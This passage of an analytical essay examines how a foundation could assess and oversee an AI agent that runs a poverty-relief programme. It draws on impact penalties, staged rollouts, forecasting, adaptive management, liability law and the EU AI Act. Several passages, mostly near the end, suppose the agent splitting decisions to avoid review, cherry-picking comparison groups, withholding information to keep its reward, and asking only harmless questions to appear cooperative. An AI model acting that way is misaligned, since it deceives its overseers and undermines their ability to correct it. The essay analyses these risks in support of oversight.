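The answer depends on the odds. If p is the chance that the aquifer refills, then, in thousands of dollars:

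install now = 10 + 30p − 30(1 − p) = 60p − 20

wait = 30p

Waiting is better when p is below two-thirds. At p = 0.9, installing now is better, since it is worth $34,000 and waiting is worth $27,000. Waiting is pointless if nobody will learn anything in the meantime, or if nothing they could learn would change the decision.

There is little evidence on how large quasi-option values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. It also warns that waiting can itself do irreversible harm, as when the climate warms while governments gather information. Delaying the poverty agent's payments by a year could also cause deaths, judging by the fall in infant mortality in Kenya.

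### How impact penalties protect options

Relative reachability and AUP also discourage an agent from closing off options, but neither accounts for how likely anyone is to need an option or how valuable it would be. Relative reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, would penalise painting a pump house as much as draining an aquifer if each made the same number of states unreachable.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty strength in AUP, λ, can loosely express how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be. That one number covers all the designer's doubt and applies equally to the payments and the pumps. Quasi-option value, by contrast, is specific to each decision, so it is large for the pumps and close to zero for a payment that the foundation can stop next month.

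The future-task method comes closest to quasi-option value because its formula includes a probability for each task that people might want done later. Krakovna and colleagues give every task the same probability, but a designer could instead use estimates of how likely each task is.

A penalty on lost options has one advantage over quasi-option value, which is that it can protect something without anybody knowing why it matters. Quasi-option value counts only doubts that somebody has thought of, so Bangladesh's planners would have assigned no value to learning about arsenic.

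### Starting in a few places

Nobody can observe how traders respond to payments until some families receive them. Governments deal with this by starting in some areas and using others for comparison. When Mexico introduced Progresa, a programme that paid poor families, it used a lottery to choose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998. The other 186 waited until late 1999. The government couldn't reach everyone at once, so the lottery mostly decided who went first. Favourable results helped the programme survive a change of government in 2000. Manuela Angelucci and Giacomo De Giorgi later found that families who didn't qualify also consumed more in the villages that started early, because they received more gifts and loans.

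The poverty agent could start in the same way. If the foundation also varied the share of families paid, it could measure spillovers. But price effects cover whole markets, and one region has only so many markets. Suppose there are 40 market areas, and maize prices typically differ between them by 6 cents for unrelated reasons. If the agent starts in five areas and compares them with the other 35, the standard error of the price difference is

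6 × √(1/5 + 1/35) ≈ 2.9 cents

A real rise of 4 cents would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 20 areas in each group, the standard error falls to 1.9 cents and the rise becomes just detectable, but the agent would be paying families in half the region. Recording prices for a year beforehand would help because the foundation could compare price changes instead of price levels.

Starting small also can't reveal responses that depend on scale, such as the Kenyan teachers' strike or a glut of onions. The foundation would have to keep comparison areas at each stage of expansion, so some poor families would wait longer.

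AI developers already release some systems in stages. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Such a release can show what early users do with a model, but reveals little about how a payment programme would affect maize prices. Developers also replace models often. If the agent runs on a new model by the time the programme expands, the first stage is still good evidence about how families and traders respond to money, but weaker evidence about how the agent behaves.

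### Forecasting from similar projects

In reference class forecasting, forecasters start from what happened to similar past projects and give less weight to the details of the new one. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. Kahneman often told of a team that expected to finish a textbook in about two years but took eight. One member knew that comparable teams had taken at least seven years, and that many had never finished, but hadn't thought to apply this to their own project.

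British transport planners have used the method since 2004. Under that year's guidance, railway planners were to add 40% to their cost estimate if they could accept an even chance of overspending, and 57% if they could accept only a one-in-five chance. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method on data from completed projects and found that it predicted cost and duration better than two standard alternatives. Using the method can also change behaviour, since a contractor who knows about the extra 57% may find ways to spend it.

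Suppose the agent estimates that its pumps will cost $1 million, and the foundation finds records of 20 earlier pumping schemes. If 16 of them overspent by 60% or less, a budget of $1.6 million should be enough about four times in five. The records can also help the foundation prepare for effects nobody has thought of. If three of the 20 schemes harmed people in ways their planners hadn't mentioned, the foundation could assume a 15% chance of similarly unforeseen harm here and set money aside for it. Few other methods would have given Bangladesh's planners any reason to expect trouble.

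This use only works if someone has recorded the harm, which is uncommon. The choice of comparison group also matters. Pumps in dry regions may have a worse record than pumps in general, and there is not yet a group of pumps that an AI chose and managed. An agent seeking approval could search hundreds of possible groups for the most favorable one, so the foundation should fix the group before seeing the agent's estimate.

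### Stopping points

In a 1978 book, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, the ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues criticised assessments that end when a project is approved. They wanted managers to treat each policy as an experiment, measure its results and revise it accordingly.

Duck hunting in the United States is one of the clearest examples of an agency setting limits without first settling a scientific dispute. Biologists disagreed about whether hunting reduces the number of mallards or mostly kills birds that would have died anyway. In 1995 the Fish and Wildlife Service began to set hunting rules using four models of the mallard population. It gave the models equal weight at first, then each year gave more weight to those that had best predicted the next count.

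Most attempts have gone worse. Carl Walters, who helped develop the method, reviewed about 100 of them in 2007. In most, managers never carried out the planned experiment, and the few who did had serious problems with monitoring. Walters blamed underfunded measurement, decision-makers who didn't want to admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead the work.

An AI agent would help with the first problem because it could easily read hundreds of well gauges every hour and compare them with its forecasts. But more measurements also produce more false alarms. If the agent checks 50 indicators a month, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by accident, two or three will cross on average even when nothing is wrong. For most indicators, the foundation would need limits that are less likely to be crossed by chance. It would also have to decide beforehand which crossings stop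 the programme and which only start an inquiry.

A limit also has to allow for delay. If the water table falls by 10 centimetres a year and moves up and down by 50 centimetres with the seasons, a few readings won't reveal the decline. Stopping the payments can itself do harm, so the plan should include a period for phasing them out.

Somebody must also be willing to stop the project if it exceeds its limits. The World Bank relaxed its conditions for the Sardar Sarovar dam when India didn't meet them. The foundation could make its own limits harder to relax by having a separate trustee release each year's money only after checking the wells. The agent shouldn't be able to change the limits, the gauges or the trustee's instructions.

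### Gaps in any stated goal

Limits and conditions cover only what somebody thought to write down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function to a contract. Economists and lawyers have long known that contracts are almost always incomplete. The parties can't think of every situation, spelling everything out costs too much, and a court can't verify some of the things they care about. The parties may also leave a question open on purpose, because a judge will know more when a dispute arises than they do when they sign.

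A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract pays only for boxes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the contract has implied terms, which come from law and custom. The worker expects to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed if it breaks. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such expectations.

Instructing the AI to keep its impact low doesn't solve the problem. The boxes may hold medical supplies that patients need urgently, and then nobody would mind a broken vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will make them sicker. What counts as wrong depends on the community and changes over time, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think a designer could write it all into the system. They propose building AI that can learn how a community would judge an action and treat disapproval as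 a penalty. They conjecture that any robust solution will need norms from outside the reward function.

The conjecture seems right for the poverty agent. "Raise the incomes of the 10,000 poorest households" leaves open whether the agent may take water that another valley uses, and people in the two valleys may disagree. A court, council or water board could decide who has the right to the water and reconsider after a drought, but more data about either valley's wishes won't settle the question. This requires such a body to exist and be reasonably honest, and poor regions may lack one.

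Contract theory also suggests changing the agent's reward. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect whatever the tests don't measure, so a fixed salary can be better. A foundation that rewards its agent heavily for measured income could expect it to neglect the wells. A weaker reward for income might produce a better overall result, even though income is the purpose of the programme.

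### Independent review and complaints

The World Bank's Inspection Panel lets outsiders point out such gaps. Its three members serve a single five-year term and are barred from working for the Bank afterwards, so they have little reason to please its managers. Two or more people can file a complaint together, even before any harm has occurred.

One of its best-known cases involved a goal much like the foundation's. In 1999 the Bank planned to help China move about 58,000 poor farmers to better land in Qinghai province, where Tibetan and Mongol people already lived. Staff had put the project in a category that didn't require a full environmental assessment. After a complaint on behalf of local people, the Panel found that the Bank had broken several of its own policies. China withdrew its loan request in 2000 and said it would pay for the project itself.

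The Panel had exposed a poor assessment, but it couldn't protect the people the assessment concerned once the Bank was no longer involved. It has no power to stop a project or award compensation. It also hears only from people who know they have been harmed, what caused it and where to complain, so its cases can't show how many harms it misses.

A similar body for the poverty agent would need access to the agent's records and the power to pause its spending. It should take complaints by phone in local languages, and neither the foundation nor the AI's developer should choose its members. Families whose wells run dry might use it. The landless family probably wouldn't, because it wouldn't know that the agent had raised the price of maize. The body would therefore have to watch prices and investigate without waiting for a complaint, which the Inspection Panel normally can't do. It would also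 need rules to enforce, and nobody has yet written the equivalent of the World Bank's policies for an AI agent.

### Liability for harm to outsiders

An operator that has to pay for the harm its agent does to outsiders has a reason to look for that harm. Liability seems to work where injuries are visible and have a known cause. Under workers' compensation in the United States, employers with worse safety records generally pay higher premiums. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that deaths at work would have been at least a fifth higher without it.

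Higher maize prices are a much harder case. Courts in many countries don't usually award damages for a purely financial loss, meaning one that involves no injury or damaged property. The European Union's new product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, cover software, including AI, but they also exclude purely financial losses. A family whose well collapsed might have a claim, but one that paid $2 a month more for maize almost certainly wouldn't, and no lawyer would take a case over that amount unless thousands of families could sue together.

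Liability can fail even when the law covers the harm. Suppose a developer can charge users the full $10 million that an AI system is worth to them, but the system has a 10% chance of doing $200 million of damage to others. The expected damage is $20 million, so the developer shouldn't release it. But a developer who believes the chance is only 2% expects to pay $4 million and releases it. A developer who knows the true odds but can't lose more than $50 million before going bankrupt also releases it, because it expects to pay only $5 million. Guerreiro and colleagues identify both problems and note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

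A regulator could instead charge the developer $20 million before release, which would stop this system. But in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer can first try a system on a limited number of users, and an optimistic developer wants to try it on too many. To correct for this, the charge would have to depend on the developer's private beliefs, and developers could then pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

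### Testing first, then approval

Guerreiro and colleagues have changed their proposal as they have revised their model. In the first version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough to reach the best outcome for society. Combining mandatory tests with liability came close when tests were cheap.

In a September 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues combined testing with approval, as regulators do for medicines, and explained why this still falls short. Developers choose how novel a system to build, and more novel systems are riskier. A regulator's threat to reject anything too novel would not be credible, because once a system has been built and a test suggests it does more good than harm, rejecting it would make people worse off. Developers know this, so they take more risk than society would choose. The poverty agent could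 similarly win approval by presenting a single finished plan that is bold and better than nothing, but worse than a modest plan that nobody has prepared.

In the May 2026 version, the regulator first decides whether a system may go straight to general release or needs a limited test, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. This achieves the best outcome in the model even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe. But the model treats the system as already designed, so it leaves out the choice of how novel to make it, which had made the 2024 result fall short.

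The size of the test matters too. In the model, the chance of learning about the harm is (test size / κ)^α, where κ is the number of people at which a test is certain to be informative and α is a number below 1. If N people would eventually use the system, the best size, up to a maximum of κ, is

test size = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1/(1 − α))

Here Λ is the expected later gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected loss per person during the test, assuming both periods count equally. Suppose the poverty agent wants to try a new scheme on some of its 10,000 households. With κ = 2,000, α = 0.5, an expected later gain of $20 per household and an expected loss of $100 per household tested, the best test covers 500 households. It has a 50% chance of being informative, which gives an expected gain of $100,000, and does $50,000 of expected harm. A test on 2,000 households would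 certainly be informative, but its expected harm of $200,000 would cancel the gain.

Two of the model's assumptions limit how far its result applies to systemic side effects. The first is that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so even a small test reveals the harm per person. The harm from a glut or a strike doesn't grow proportionally, so a small test may not reveal it. The second is that withdrawing a system ends its effects. If nobody can reverse a release, the test loses its purpose, and the regulator should allow only systems whose expected benefits already exceed their expected harm. That would be the right rule for the pumps if they could ruin the aquifer within the first year.

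### What AI law assesses today

The fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act is the closest legal counterpart to an ex ante assessment of a programme. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must complete one before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. In it, they describe how they will use the system, which groups it could harm, how people will oversee it and how those affected can complain. They send the results to a regulator, but don't need its approval. High-risk systems include those that help public authorities decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, so a European government's version of the poverty agent would probably need an assessment.

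These rules don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The assessment covers a particular use of a system, and the user must update the assessment if the facts change. Other parts of the Act continue to apply after release, requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor their systems' performance and developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. But no part of the Act requires a new assessment when an agent already in use decides to buy 300 pumps. Similarly, Canada's federal departments must publish an assessment before they start using an automated system for certain decisions.

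Development agencies generally assess projects rather than the people who design them. The World Bank, for example, assesses a dam but not its engineer. An AI with a broad goal needs both kinds of assessment. Approving the AI system reveals little about the effects of a particular project, such as installing pumps, and reviewing that project does little to predict what the system will do next.

### Speed, copies and self-written assessments

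A reviewer can't examine everything an agent does. If the agent makes 400 decisions a day and each review takes an hour, the foundation needs 50 full-time reviewers. It could limit review to large decisions, but then the agent could split them into smaller ones, as developers split projects to avoid environmental assessments. A better trigger would be a running total, such as all the water the agent's pumps draw in a year, however many purchases that involves.

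An AI agent's speed makes some assessment practices easier. The agent can write down a forecast before each purchase and grade it later, which agencies rarely pay anyone to do. Researchers can also give the agent the same decision again with one fact changed, which they can't do with a human official. For example, they can test whether the agent would still buy the pumps if the wells belonged to the foundation's donors.

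Many copies of an agent may make the same mistake. Suppose ten regions each hire a different planner, and each planner has a 10% chance of overlooking a hazard like arsenic. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten overlook it is one in ten billion. If the regions instead use ten copies of one AI system that reason in the same way, the chance could be as high as one in ten. The average number of failures is one in both cases, but if all the copies fail together, no region is left to help the others or to show what went wrong. The regions should therefore start at different times or use different systems. Copies working in neighbouring regions could also spoil the comparison areas unless somebody coordinates their plans.

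The hardest difference to deal with is that the agent may write its own assessment. Human developers often do this too, but different people usually collect the data, check the report and run the project. An AI agent could do all three, so an effect it failed to consider would be missing from the forecast, the monitoring and the review. Asking a second copy to check the first would catch careless errors, but probably not a shared blind spot.

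The agent may also have a reason to withhold information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system which expects people to change its reward could do this to keep the present one. They suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might be a sign that its goals are close to people's own, since a system with different goals loses more when people overrule it. But they add that a system could exploit this by asking often about harmless matters and never about important ones. The foundation would learn more from evidence that the agent doesn't control, such as a gauge in the next valley read by the people who drink from the well.
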